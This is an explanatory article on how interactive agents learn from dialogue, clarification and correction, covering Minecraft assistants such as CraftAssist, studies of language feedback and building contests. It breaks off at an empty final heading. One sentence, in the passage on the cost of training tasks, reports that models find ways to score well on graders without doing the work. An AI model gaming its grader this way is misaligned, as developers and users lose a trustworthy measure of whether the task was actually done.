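# Learning from dialogue, clarification and correction in interactive agents

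## Rare tasks and the idea of teaching by conversation

An interactive agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for a person and exchanges messages with them while doing so. Examples include voice assistants, coding agents, robots that take spoken orders, and computer-controlled game characters that follow commands typed in chat. Learning from dialogue is the study of how such a program can improve through the conversation itself, so that it behaves differently after someone explains a word, answers a question or objects to a mistake.

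Szlam, Gray and colleagues at Facebook AI Research set out a programme for this in *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?* (2019). They pointed out that machine learning had done best on single, difficult, well-defined tasks with a large amount of data for each. They wanted instead to study competence across a large number of simple, loosely described tasks, many of which the agent has seen only a few times or never. They proposed doing this in Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of cubic blocks.

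### The long tail of requests

Tasks are long-tailed when people request a few of them often and very many of them rarely or once. Suppose that a building assistant in a game receives 1,000 requests in a month (the numbers are invented):

| Request | Times in the month |
|---|---|
| "come here" | 240 |
| "build a house" | 150 |
| "dig a hole" | 110 |
| "undo that" | 90 |
| "follow me" | 60 |
| 40 other requests, 2 to 10 times each | 170 |
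| 180 other requests, once each (for example, "put a moat round the chicken farm") | 180 |

Five commands account for 65% of the traffic, and a programmer could write code for each of them. But 180 of the 225 different requests came in only once, and next month's one-off requests will mostly be new.

Real chatbot usage appears to include a long tail of less common tasks. Anthropic (2026) matched a sample of conversations with its chatbot Claude to a catalogue of occupational tasks, and the ten most common tasks made up only 19% of conversations in February 2026. Three months earlier the share was 24%, in a sample that covered over 3,000 different work tasks. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in workplaces, also found a long tail of activities outside the largest categories. Less common tasks account for a smaller share of usage than their number suggests. In older data,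 the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that the bottom 80% of task categories made up just 12.7% of Claude.ai usage. Even so, covering only the top fifth of 3,000 tasks would mean handling 600 kinds of task, and each category is broad. "Debugging software", for example, is a single category but means something different in every codebase.

The usual ways to add a skill work badly for rare tasks. Developers can collect a dataset of many examples with the right answers attached, or write a reward function, which is code that computes a number (the reward) measuring how good an action or outcome was. Either is worth the effort for a common request like "come here". But there is only one example of a request to dig a moat round the chicken farm, and the player would finish digging it by hand long before anyone could gather a few hundred more.

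Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, drew on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and at the companies that build training tasks for them. Several said a task costs $200 to $2,000, including the automatic grader that scores each attempt. At that rate, building tasks for the 180 one-off requests in the invented log would cost $36,000 to $360,000, for one month of one assistant's use. The grader is also hard to get right, because models find ways to score well without doing the work, and closing the loopholes takes many rounds of revision. In robotics, too, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe hand-written reward functions as slow to design and hard to align with what people intend.

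Nobody builds a grader for each customer's request. AI companies train on many tasks and rely on the resulting general ability to cover the rest, and it now covers a great deal. A general model can even replace the hand-written reward function. For *SIMA 2* (2025), a game-playing agent, Google DeepMind had its Gemini model score video of each attempt from 0 to 100, then trained the agent on the scored attempts. The 2019 argument has therefore lost much of its force about the cost of building graders, but it holds up better about the meaning of requests. General ability does not reveal which building a particular player has in mind or how a particular team likes its files named, and a grader that works from a misread request will reward the wrong thing. Someone has to supply the missing information, and the person who made the request usually has it.

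### What a person can supply

A person could teach an agent the meaning of "every other block" in several ways. They could label pictures of towers as alternating or not. They could use rewards, where the agent builds something, receives a 1 or a 0, and has to find out by trial what earned it. They could give a demonstration by building an alternating tower while the agent records the steps. Or they could say something like "no, you've coloured two in a row". This last method is language feedback, which is anything a person says about an agent's behaviour, as opposed to a score, that the agent can learn from.

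Language does not replace other kinds of supervision, because knowing what a campfire is does not teach an agent to move the mouse to the right menu. Most of the training data for *SIMA 2* consists of recordings of people playing, some of them in pairs, with one person giving live instructions while the other played. Two Gemini models without that training completed 3.2% and 7.0% of the same kind of game tasks, despite having been trained on an enormous amount of text.

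People's messages to an agent also take different forms. An instruction, such as "make every other block red", tells the agent what to do now. A clarification turn is the agent's question about an unclear instruction, such as whether the red blocks should stop at the roof, together with the person's answer. A definition ties a word to a meaning for later use ("'every other' means you skip one each time"). A correction says what was wrong or what should have been done instead. One sentence can serve two of these purposes. "Make every other block red" is an ordinary instruction at the start of a task, but halfway through a grey tower it also revises an earlier instruction, and the agent has to notice that.

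### Two imagined conversations

Szlam and colleagues illustrated what they were after with two short dialogues, neither of which any system of the time could have held.

The first begins with a player asking for a tower 15 blocks tall with a giant smiley on top. To obey, the assistant needs to know what a tower and a smiley are, that 15 is the height, and where "on top" is. The researchers thought this nontrivial but within reach. While the assistant is building, the player interrupts, "wait, stop, make every other block red". The assistant must then work out that "stop" does not mean abandoning the job, and that the new order applies to the half-built tower. In the most ambitious version, it understands this but does not know the phrase "every other", so it asks what the phrase means. The player demonstrates by stacking blocks in alternating colours, and the assistant generalises the pattern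 to new situations.

Each turn narrows the problem a little. The assistant learns from the interruption that its current plan is wrong, and since it understands "red", "block" and "this tower", only one phrase is left to explain. By asking about that phrase, it shows the player exactly what to teach. Without the question, the assistant would be puzzled to receive a stack of coloured blocks in the middle of a building job. The demonstration then supplies the pattern, but not how far to extend it. One stack fits "alternate these two colours", "alternate going upwards" and the intended "skip one each time, in any row of things". The dialogue gives a mechanism for every step except this last one, generalising.

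In the second dialogue the player says, "go over to that tower with the gargoyles". The assistant does not know the word "gargoyles", but it can see only one tower, so it guesses that the word has something to do with that tower and walks over. It asks whether this tower has gargoyles, and the player confirms that it does. It then asks what a gargoyle is, and the player says it is the monster on top of the tower. The assistant already knows "top", so it can conclude that a gargoyle is a part of the tower and not a general property, such as being tall. It also links "gargoyle" with "monster", which could mislead it because Minecraft has moving creatures of its own. It removes the doubt by going to the top and asking "is it this?", to which the player again says "yes". It now has one located example of a gargoyle and a rough idea of which blocks belong to it.

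The player has spoken four times, and two of those turns were a single word. An agent could reach the same knowledge from many objects labelled "gargoyle", or from rewards over many games for walking to the right thing. The researchers claimed that conversation could be far more sample efficient, meaning that the agent would need far fewer examples or interactions to reach a given level of performance. They argued this from the example and did not measure it, though later experiments did. They also recognised that asking three questions about one word could become tiresome if repeated, and they listed a "succession of annoying questions" among the things that an assistant must avoid.

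In 2019 they called this level of dialogue "science fiction". Language models have since made conversation with agents routine, and *SIMA 2* can converse inside a 3D game and ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. Researchers are still studying how agents can retain what they are taught and apply it elsewhere. In *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), coding agents with a searchable memory of users' past corrections still violated 57.5% of the preferences that applied to their new tasks.

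### Why a game

Szlam and colleagues ruled out commercial voice assistants for such research, even though these already handled thousands of kinds of request in 2019. Their reasons were that the assistants are proprietary, need hundreds of engineers to maintain, and serve paying customers, on whom a company will not want to experiment.

Minecraft makes tasks easier to carry out. The world is a coarse grid with simple physics and few types of blocks and creatures, so a programmer with access to the game's internal state can script the execution of a task. Once the assistant knows what to build and where, ordinary code places the blocks. The remaining problem is working out what the player wants, which is the part the group cared about. The game also gives the player and assistant some common knowledge to reason from. If someone says "build a smiley", the assistant can infer that the smiley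 should be made of blocks, because players build with blocks. It can also relate "small" to a number of blocks and "close" to a number of steps.

Minecraft also had many potential teachers. It had 91 million monthly players in October 2018, and they already talked to one another by text chat while building together. They might enjoy teaching an assistant, and the researchers treated this as a research question in its own right, since bored players stop teaching. Mistakes do little harm in the game because something like a misplaced roof is easy to remove.

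The obvious objection is that hand-written scripts do not scale, and that an agent that relies on them never builds up an understanding of its own. The group accepted this risk. They argued that understanding intent is difficult in its own right, and that researchers could work on it immediately without waiting for better learning algorithms. Later work somewhat supports their view that understanding intent can be separated from carrying out tasks. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents into a new world with the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. Using a standard open-source library for Minecraft bots, the agents wrote 2,783 programs of their own and won in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after 605 deaths. Execution no longer needs a human to script it. But the game itself defined the goal, so the agents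 did not have to work out what a player wanted or adjust when a player changed their mind.

### Where a lesson can stay

Even if the gargoyle conversation goes well, whether the assistant still knows the word next week depends on where the lesson was stored. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods of this kind partly by how long the effect of the words lasts. The lesson can be stored in the conversation, in an external memory or rule store, or in the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

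The conversation is the easiest place to keep what a person teaches. A language model takes the preceding text as part of its input, so an explanation given a minute ago affects the next reply with no change to the weights. This is called in-context learning, and it works immediately but ends when the text drops out of the input. The agent in *SIMA 2* has a relatively short memory because it must respond quickly and a long input would slow it down. Robots have the same limit. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), shifting the workspace made a robot's policy (the trained model that chooses its movements) miss its grasps. One sentence of correction from a person restored success, but the robot retained nothing, so every new shift or task needed a new sentence.

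An external memory keeps the lesson outside the model, as a note that the agent can look up. The Minecraft assistant that the Facebook group built had a simple one. *CraftAssist* (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, 2019) describes how a player could say "that brown thing is a shed", and the program would write the name into a database next to that object. This lets the assistant find that shed again, but the note alone does not help it recognise another. Newer memories are meant to apply more widely. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026), 20 people watched a simulated robot and commented freely. A language model paraphrased each comment and filed it under an action, an object and a scene, so that the robot could use it on new tasks. People can read, edit and delete such notes, but agents do not always act on them. The coding agents that Zhou and colleagues tested complied with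 users' rules 55.0% of the time when the rules were written out in full in their input, and 70.1% of the time when each rule stated when it applied and a separate check examined the agent's work.

Putting a lesson into the weights requires further training, but the agent then no longer needs to look up a note. Some evidence suggests that lessons stored this way carry over to other tasks. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent trained small add-on sets of weights on three tasks from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and its success rate over a stream of 165 GAIA tasks rose from 36.4% to 52.7%. Those lessons came from the agent's own mistakes, so it is unclear how well the same method would work with a sentence from a user. Training can also weaken a model's existing abilities. After its training on gameplay, *SIMA 2* scored 8.4% lower on a coding test than the Gemini model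 it started from, 15.4% lower in mathematics and 19.5% lower on science questions.

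## What a sentence teaches that a score does not

Szlam and colleagues used an imagined dialogue to argue that conversation would let an agent learn from many fewer examples. Counting information in bits gives a rough estimate of how many fewer. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely.

### Counting bits

Suppose a player wants a window in a wall 50 blocks wide and 20 blocks high, and has one of its 1,000 blocks in mind. The assistant has no idea which, so identifying the block takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the player only gives scores, the assistant removes a block, receives a 0 or a 1, and tries another. A yes/no score carries at most one bit, but the first one carries only about 0.01 bits on average because the answer is nearly always no. An assistant that never repeats a guess will need about 500 attempts on average.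 If the player instead says "third row up, seventh from the left", that one message supplies all 10 bits. Even "somewhere in the bottom row" narrows the search to 50 blocks, or about 25 attempts on average.

A finer score would narrow the gap. A number from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits, and if it measured the distance to the right block, the assistant could find the window in a few attempts. But different faults can get the same score. In an example from *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), a critique of a correct but redundant answer and a critique of a compact answer full of typos might both become a reward of 0.8.

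The sentence conveys all 10 bits only if the assistant can interpret it. If the player leaves out "up", "the third row" could mean the third from the top or the third from the bottom. That leaves two possible blocks, so the assistant has received nine bits and must either guess or ask which block the player means. An assistant that confidently picks the wrong one is worse off than one that receives scores, because it has ruled out the right block, whereas an accurate score of 0 rules out only wrong blocks.

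The count also applies only to this window. Like the stack of alternating blocks in the imagined dialogue, the sentence fits more than one rule. In the next house, the player might want the window in the third row again, or opposite the door.

### When language is exponentially faster

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, turned the intuition into theorems. In their setting, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reply in text, but never sees the reward that the action earns. The agent considers a set of hypotheses about how the problem works (for a film recommender, about the user's tastes) and discards those that the replies contradict.

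The guarantees need a set of hypotheses that includes the true one, plus three assumptions:

- The agent can work out from any hypothesis how much reward each action would earn.
- It has a "hypothesis verifier", which takes an action, a reply and a hypothesis, and returns 0 if they are consistent and a penalty if they are not.
- The feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis incurs no larger a penalty than any other.

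For the wall, the verifier is the ability to understand "third row up", and feedback is unbiased if the player does not systematically point to the wrong block.

Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its transfer eluder dimension. An action *a* is independent of the actions before it if there are two hypotheses, η and η′, that predict rewards for *a* differing by more than ε, even though replies generated under η′ to the earlier actions barely contradict η (the total excess penalty is at most ε²). The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it, for some tolerance of at least ε. Roughly, it counts how many times the agent can still mispredict a reward after accounting for earlier replies. When the dimension is small, the agent can learn a lot about the reward from each reply.

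Their main example is a hidden chain of L reasoning steps with k options at each step, where the reward is 1 only if every step is right. The table shows how the dimension grows under four kinds of feedback. Its values are illustrative and ignore constant factors.

| Feedback | Growth | 3 steps, 10 options | 10 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right (reward) | k^L | 1,000 | 10 billion |
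| Position of the first mistake | k × L | 30 | 100 |
| Correction of the first mistake | L | 3 | 10 |
| The whole correct chain | constant | 1 | 1 |

With the reward alone, the agent has to try whole combinations. If it also knows where the first mistake is, it can get one step right before moving to the next, with at most 10 options to try each time. This produces the exponential saving, and the only feedback it requires is a single number, the position of the mistake. An automatic test that located the error would therefore work as well as words. A correction also removes the need to search within each step.

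The group also proved, more generally, that if the verifier can tell apart any two hypotheses that differ in reward, learning from language is no harder than learning from reward, by this measure. If the feedback is random text, the dimension is infinite. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) applies the result to critiques of a language model's reasoning, on the grounds that a critique contains strictly more information than a right/wrong mark. This argument requires the critiques to be accurate.

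Xu and colleagues designed an algorithm called HELiX to show that an agent could exploit this. It keeps the hypotheses that fit the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise, it picks the hypothesis that predicts the highest achievable reward and takes the best action under it. The total reward it loses over T rounds, compared with always acting optimally, grows no faster than about T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension. In practice, a language model proposes the hypotheses and scores the actions. In the guessing games Battleship and Minesweeper, this version collected more reward than asking the same model to reason once and act.

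The theory assumes a working verifier, which is the ability to understand feedback, and it is uncertain how well language models can do this. The dimension is also not a lower bound on difficulty. If a reply names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the others, the dimension can be infinite even though the agent can solve the problem in one step.

### From remarks to preferences

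People say things like "good job" or "I don't like that one", and rarely give the position of the first mistake. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) built programs that use such remarks to estimate what the speaker wants.

They first recorded 104 pairs of people playing a game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot around and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. The other, the teacher, could see the values and sent chat messages afterwards. The researchers sorted the teachers' remarks into three forms according to what each was about:

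- Evaluative feedback ("Not a good move") is about what the learner just did.
- Imperative feedback ("Top left would have been better") is about what the learner should have done.
- Descriptive feedback ("I think Yellow is bad") is about features of the world.

Their method first gives each remark a sentiment, which is a positive or negative number, and then works out which features the sentiment applies to. For evaluative feedback these are the features of the objects that the learner collected, for imperative feedback those of the objects it should have collected, and for descriptive feedback those that the teacher named. The program then looks for values that explain the sentiments, using the regression

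sentiment = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + noise,

where each w is the value that the teacher places on a feature and each f is that feature's share of the remark.

A small example has two features, pink and yellow. The program starts with an estimate of 0 for each and a variance of 25, which puts most of the probability between −10 and 10. The noise has a variance of ½. These settings are the researchers', but the remarks and their sentiments are invented.

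1. The learner collects one pink and one yellow object, and the teacher says "not bad", with a sentiment of +3. Each feature has a share of ½, so both estimates rise to 2.9. The program now has a good idea of the average of the two values, but it is exactly as uncertain as before about the difference between them.
2. The teacher adds "yellow is bad", with a sentiment of −3. The whole share falls on yellow, and its estimate drops to −2.8. The estimate for pink jumps to 8.1, although nobody mentioned pink. The teacher was fairly pleased with the pair, and if yellow was bad, pink must have been good.

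"Not bad" served as a score here. Repeating it after the same two objects would never have distinguished pink from yellow, but a remark mentioning one colour did so immediately.

Sumers and colleagues compared three learners. The "literal" one worked as in the example. The "pragmatic" one also assumed that naming something without a judgement ("pink circles") is a recommendation, and that features the teacher leaves out are not worth pursuing. The third was a small neural network that learned to predict the teacher's values directly from the recorded games. The researchers then paired each of 148 new people with one of the three learners. Over ten levels, the literal learner averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score, the neural network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners had averaged 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their scores after each level.

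In a separate test on the recorded remarks, the pragmatic learner reached 58.2% with only descriptive feedback, 50.4% with only evaluative feedback and 31.7% with only imperative feedback. But the human teachers gave evaluative feedback in 63% of rounds and descriptive feedback in only 34%. They tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved. So much of what people say to a learner is a score put into words, and estimates of how much language saves should allow for that. The low figure for imperatives may be partly due to the game, since an instruction like "top left" picks out a group of mixed objects in one layout and describes preferences only indirectly.

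### Explanations as labelling rules

A label, like a score, carries little information. An annotator who marks a sentence "yes" or "no" supplies one bit, despite having read and understood the sentence. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) asked annotators to give their reasons as well.

In one task, annotators judged whether a news sentence suggested that two named people were married. An annotator might explain the judgment by noting that the words "her husband" appear within three words of the second name. A semantic parser, a program that translates sentences into commands a computer can execute, converted each explanation into several candidate rules for labelling other sentences. Filters then discarded any rule that mislabelled the original sentence, labelled every sentence alike, or duplicated another rule. The researchers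 applied the remaining rules to thousands of unlabelled sentences and combined the results by vote, giving less weight to rules that often conflicted with the rest. They then trained an ordinary classifier on the resulting labels.

They compared 30 explanations with different numbers of plain labels on three tasks. Writing 30 explanations took about as long as giving 60 labels. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

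| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | Labels needed to overtake the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouses in the news | 50.1 | 15.9 | between 3,000 and 10,000 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | between 1,000 and 3,000 |
| Interactions between proteins | 47.3 | 42.1 | between 150 and 300 |

The reduction was about a hundredfold on the spouse task and much smaller on the protein task. On the protein task, 150 labels scored 46.8, almost as high as the explanations, but took roughly two and a half times as long to produce. Plain labels also eventually scored higher than explanations on every task, because the rules introduce errors that accurate labels do not. The disease result is weaker evidence about ordinary annotators, since its explanations were English translations of rules that other researchers had already written as code.

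The parser was crude. Only 10% of the 156 candidate rules it produced for the spouse task were correct. The filters cut these to 19 rules, of which 84% were correct. With both the parser and the filters, the average F1 score over the three tasks was 46.6. Removing the filters lowered it to 31.2, while keeping them and replacing the parser with perfect interpretations done by hand raised it only to 46.8. An agent can therefore learn from sentences it understands imperfectly if it can check its interpretations against an example. A correction usually comes with such an example, namely the behaviour that the person is correcting.

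### Learning from descriptions of what happened

A sentence can teach an agent even if it contains no judgement. In *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021), an agent is given a request, attempts it, and receives only a description of what it did. If the request was "turn right, walk to the kitchen" and the teacher describes the result as "turn right, walk to the bedroom", the agent has failed, but it now has a correct example of how to carry out a different request. It stores the description with its path and trains on the pair as if someone had asked for that path. Later, it can combine "turn right" from this walk with "kitchen" from another.

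An untrained agent's attempts are too poor to be worth describing, so Nguyen and colleagues mixed them with plausible paths from a separate exploration policy and gradually reduced the share of those paths. Without the mixing, the agent learned almost nothing.

They tested the method on navigating photographed houses and on editing words according to instructions such as "replace all n with c". The teachers were simulations built from human-written data, and every agent started with random weights.

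| Teaching method | Navigation success | Word-editing success |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 32.0% | 93.0% |
| Descriptions | 31.9% | 89.0% |
| Yes/no reward | 20.5% | 0.0% |

Agents trained on descriptions did clearly better than agents trained on rewards and nearly as well as agents trained on demonstrations, and their teacher did not have to be able to steer the agent or write the editing code. But the agent needed about 406,000 descriptions to reach 30% success in navigation, far more than any person will write, compared with 45,000 demonstrations. Much of that training presumably went into learning English from nothing, which an agent built on a language model no longer has to do. The reward-trained agents also started without any English, and the researchers knew of no earlier work that had trained agents on these two problems by reward without examples to start from.

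### Comparisons with language models

Recent experiments start with models already trained on text. Researchers usually compare their methods with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model makes several attempts at each question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

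Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had a language model attempt a problem, read a critique from a second model and try again. They then trained the first model to give the improved answer on its first attempt, and tested it without critiques. On puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth, accuracy was 37.3% after ordinary GRPO and 80.2% after training with critiques. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the gain was much smaller, from 52.6% to 54.8%. Showing the model critiques during GRPO training and rewarding it only for its results over both attempts taught it to use a critique, but left its first answers to the lying puzzles no more accurate than ordinary GRPO did, at 35.2%.

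In their most direct test of words against scores, they kept the training method the same but replaced each critique with a single sentence saying whether the previous answer was correct. The model did worse on both the puzzles and the mathematics, so the content of the critiques mattered, not just the chance to try again. However, the critic had 235 billion parameters and the learner had 8 billion, so some of the benefit may have come from information that a stronger model could supply but a person with no expertise in the task could not.

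Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoided this problem by using no stronger model. Their learner wrote programs and received error messages, such as a division by zero on line 73. The same model then reread its own answer with the message in its input, and the researchers compared how likely it found each token (a word or piece of a word) before and after seeing the message:

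credit for a token = log (probability with the feedback ÷ probability without it).

Training makes tokens with negative credit less likely and those with positive credit more likely. The method is a form of credit assignment, which means working out which action caused a success or failure. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, while this method assigns most of the negative credit to the few tokens where the mistake lies. On a set of programming problems, it reached 48.8% accuracy against 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many generated answers.

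Error messages account for only part of this. When one of the model's attempts at a problem had succeeded, the model could also see that solution. On science and tool-use tasks that returned only a score, this raised accuracy from 66.6% to 70.2%. The advantage on programming problems also grew with model size, which is consistent with the condition that feedback helps only to the extent that the learner can understand it.

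Feedback can also give too much away. *LANPO* (2025) warns that a model trained on feedback about earlier attempts at the same question may copy the right answer, which improves its training results but hurts its performance on new questions. In LANPO, the model instead criticises and revises its past attempts without seeing the correct answer, and it still learned from fewer samples than a model trained with GRPO.

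## How a Minecraft assistant turns chat into tasks

An agent can only learn from a sentence it can interpret. In CraftAssist, the Minecraft assistant that Gray and colleagues released in 2019, a chain of small programs interprets each sentence. Programmers wrote many of them by hand, so it is easy to follow a sentence through the system and see where the interpretation can go wrong.

### From sentence to movement

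When a player types "go to the blue house", CraftAssist takes six steps:

1. A dialogue manager checks the message for obscene words and passes it to the semantic parser. The parser is a neural network that receives only the text, with no information about what is in the game world.
2. The parser turns the sentence into a logical form, which Gray and colleagues call an action dictionary.
3. The dialogue manager reads the type of message from the dictionary and picks a matching dialogue object, which is a program for handling messages of that type. The four types are commands, questions about what the assistant knows, information for it to remember, and messages that need no action.
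4. The dialogue object searches the assistant's memory, a database of things in the world, for an object tagged both "blue" and "house", and looks up its coordinates.
5. It creates a Move task with those coordinates and puts it on the task stack. A stack is a pile in which the newest item comes first.
6. The Move task finds a route with a standard path-finding algorithm and walks the assistant there step by step, removing and replacing blocks that are in the way.

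Simplified, the action dictionary from step 2 looks like this:

```
type:      command from a human
action:    MOVE
location:  an object
             colour = word 3
             name   = word 4
```

In "go to the blue house", word 3 is "blue" and word 4 is "house", counting from zero. The parser outputs the positions of these words, and their meaning is looked up in the database, so the parser can handle names that weren't in its training data. For example, it can mark "pagoda" as a name in "go to the blue pagoda" even if it has no information about what a pagoda is.

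The assistant fills its database partly by regularly scanning its surroundings. It treats each connected group of artificially placed blocks as one object and works out the object's colour from its most common blocks. Names come mainly from players, so the assistant can find a blue object by itself but may not know that the object is a house unless a player has told it.

Tasks can pause and resume, and a task can add another that runs first. For example, if the assistant is too far away to build, the Build task adds a Move task. Players can also tell the assistant to stop, resume or undo. These commands cover "wait, stop" in the dialogue that Szlam and colleagues imagined, but not "make every other block red", because the assistant had no action for recolouring a half-built tower.

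### Asking and remembering

A second stack, the dialogue stack, keeps track of unfinished conversations. Suppose a player says "destroy the red cube" and there are two. The dialogue object handling the command puts a ConfirmReferenceObject on top of itself, which adds an object that asks the player which cube they mean, and then one that waits for the reply. As long as the stack is not empty, the next message goes to the object on top, so the assistant treats "yes" as an answer and not as a new command. Once it has the answer, it returns to the original command and destroys the right cube. The stack only lets the assistant ask questions, and deciding when a question is worth the player's time is a harder problem.

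When someone names an object, as in "that brown thing is a shed", the parser instead marks the sentence as information to remember. The dialogue object then finds the brown thing and adds a record with three parts: the object's identifier, "has_tag" and "shed". The search in step 4 can use this record without retraining. Praise such as "that was really cool" also becomes a tag, but Gray and colleagues describe no mechanism for using it to change what the assistant builds.

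### What the parser learned from

The parser learned from sentences paired with their correct action dictionaries. Gray and colleagues released pairs from four sources. The accuracy figures come from *CraftAssist Instruction Parsing* (Jernite, Srinet and colleagues, 2019), which tested parsers on an earlier version of the data. They are for the parser that did best in live play, and a sentence counts as correct only if the parser gets the whole dictionary right.

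| Source of the sentences | Pairs released | Parsed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A script filling in templates | 800,000 | 98.0% |
| People rewording the script's sentences | 25,402 | 77.1% |
| People imagining commands for an assistant | 2,513 | 19.5% |
| People playing with the assistant | 708 | 46.5% |

A template is a sentence with blanks. One template combines a word for moving, a phrase like "a little" and a direction to produce "go a little to the left" and the dictionary paired with it. The script can generate any number of these pairs, but they all come from 3,900 templates, so 800,000 pairs contain much less variety than one would expect from their number. Jernite and colleagues trained a parser on templates alone, and it correctly parsed fewer than 40% of the reworded sentences. Training on rewordings alone raised this to as much as 65%, and training on both raised it to about 80%.

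This imbalance is worst for rare requests, which the templates usually miss because the researchers did not think of them. Fewer than one pair in 1,000 came from someone actually playing. The action dictionary could express 86% of the imagined commands, but no version of the parser got more than 20% completely right, so most of these failures were due to unfamiliar wording rather than missing abilities.

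Jernite and colleagues raised accuracy in live play from 25.5% to 46.5% with a simple change, picking training examples to match the mix of actions that players asked for. This makes the parser more likely to predict common actions, especially building, but adds no new wordings. More sentences from people would add new wordings, and a later dataset that Srinet, Jernite and colleagues (2020) published under the same title has about 7,000 such sentences.

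### How a request can fail

*Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction* (Sun, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) lists the ways a successor to CraftAssist could fail to carry out a command. Some of these failures are much easier to fix through conversation than others.

| Failure | Example | What conversation can do |
|---|---|---|
| The command language cannot express the request | "let's play chess" | Little, unless the player can describe it using existing commands |
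| The request contains an unknown concept | "build a camel" | Part of the job: the player can build a camel, name it and ask for a copy |
| The parser misreads the sentence | An unusual wording of "dig a hole" | The player can rephrase, but the parser will make the same mistake next time |
| The assistant does not recognise an object | A shed with no name in the database | The player can name it, and the name lasts |
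| The assistant retrieves the wrong object from memory | Two red cubes | A clarification turn settles which one |

Conversation helps most with the last two, where the missing information is a fact about the world that can be stored in the database. It helps least with chess, which would need a programmer. It helps partly with misreadings. Rephrasing a command can get that one task done, and Sun and colleagues made lasting repairs by retraining the parser on errors that players had reported.

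The assistant also has to notice that something is wrong before it can ask. A name that matches nothing in the database, or matches two things, is an obvious signal. But if the parser misreads a sentence and produces a valid dictionary for the wrong action, the assistant gets no such signal. The player sees only that the assistant has done something odd, and may not know why. The researchers estimate that players reported fewer than half of the misreadings.

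### Separate parts or a single model

The alternative to this design is an end-to-end model, a single neural network that takes in the chat and the game world and outputs movements and block placements. Gray and colleagues chose separate parts partly because walking to a distant house may take hundreds of steps, which path-finding code handles easily but a network would have to learn. Collecting sentences paired with their dictionaries is also easier than recording everything a human assistant does. Developers can check the database to see what information the assistant has stored, and in principle could reuse the parser in another game by rewriting only the code that carries out the commands.

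There was also no suitable data to train an end-to-end assistant. Szlam and colleagues pointed out that recordings of ordinary gameplay do not show how an assistant should behave, and that having people play the assistant's role does not scale well. An untrained assistant would be too unresponsive for players to want to teach it.

The main objection is that hand-built parts limit what the agent can learn. CraftAssist can learn the name of any object, but it cannot learn a new kind of action from a player. A programmer has to extend the action dictionary, write code to handle the new action, and add examples to the parser's training data. Gray and colleagues conceded this limit, and they also conceded that errors accumulate along the chain of parts. If four parts each work 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain works only 66% of the time. They planned to separate the parser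 less strictly from the game world, since a parser without access to the world cannot use it to resolve an ambiguous sentence.

This objection is strong for rare tasks, which programmers are least likely to have provided for. But it applies more to a fixed list of actions than to modular design itself. Language models have since made it possible for one part of a system to write new actions, so the system can do tasks beyond its original list.

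### Contests in collaborative building

Before language models became the dominant approach, researchers tried to improve building agents by training them on more human dialogue. The IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding) contests of 2021 and 2022 used a Minecraft-like world in which an "architect" describes a structure and a "builder" constructs it. *IGLU 2022* (2022), the proposal for the second contest, defined an interactive agent as one that follows instructions correctly, asks for clarification when needed, and quickly adapts newly acquired skills.

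*IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports on 8,136 instructions that people wrote for one-minute building jobs and other people tried to follow. The builders marked 13% of the instructions as unclear and wrote a question for each, usually about colour, direction, the number of blocks or which blocks to change. When three annotators reassessed 100 instructions, their agreement on which were unclear was only "fair", so there is often no single right answer about whether to ask for clarification.

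The contest scored asking and building separately. The top three entries averaged an F1 score of 76 out of 100 at predicting whether an instruction needed a question. They were worse at choosing the question, even though they only had to rank questions people had already written. Building was much harder, and the best agent's F1 score, which compares its block changes with the correct ones, was 25.4. No agent completed the task in 45 paired trials with human architects. Because of the separate scoring, the results do not show how much an answer would have helped a builder. Neither task measured the quick adaptation in the organisers' definition.

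*BAP v2* (Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses 509 recorded games between a human architect and a human builder. The conversations include builders' questions ("Where does the 6 start") and architects' corrections ("too much overlap unfortunately"). A model reads the conversation so far and predicts which blocks the builder placed or removed next. The best system, a fine-tuned language model, reached an F1 score of 53.0, six points above the previous best. Its main weakness was spatial reasoning, such as working out where "behind the 7 from your perspective" is. The system could use the answers that human builders had received, but it asked no questions itself.

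### Language models in place of the parser

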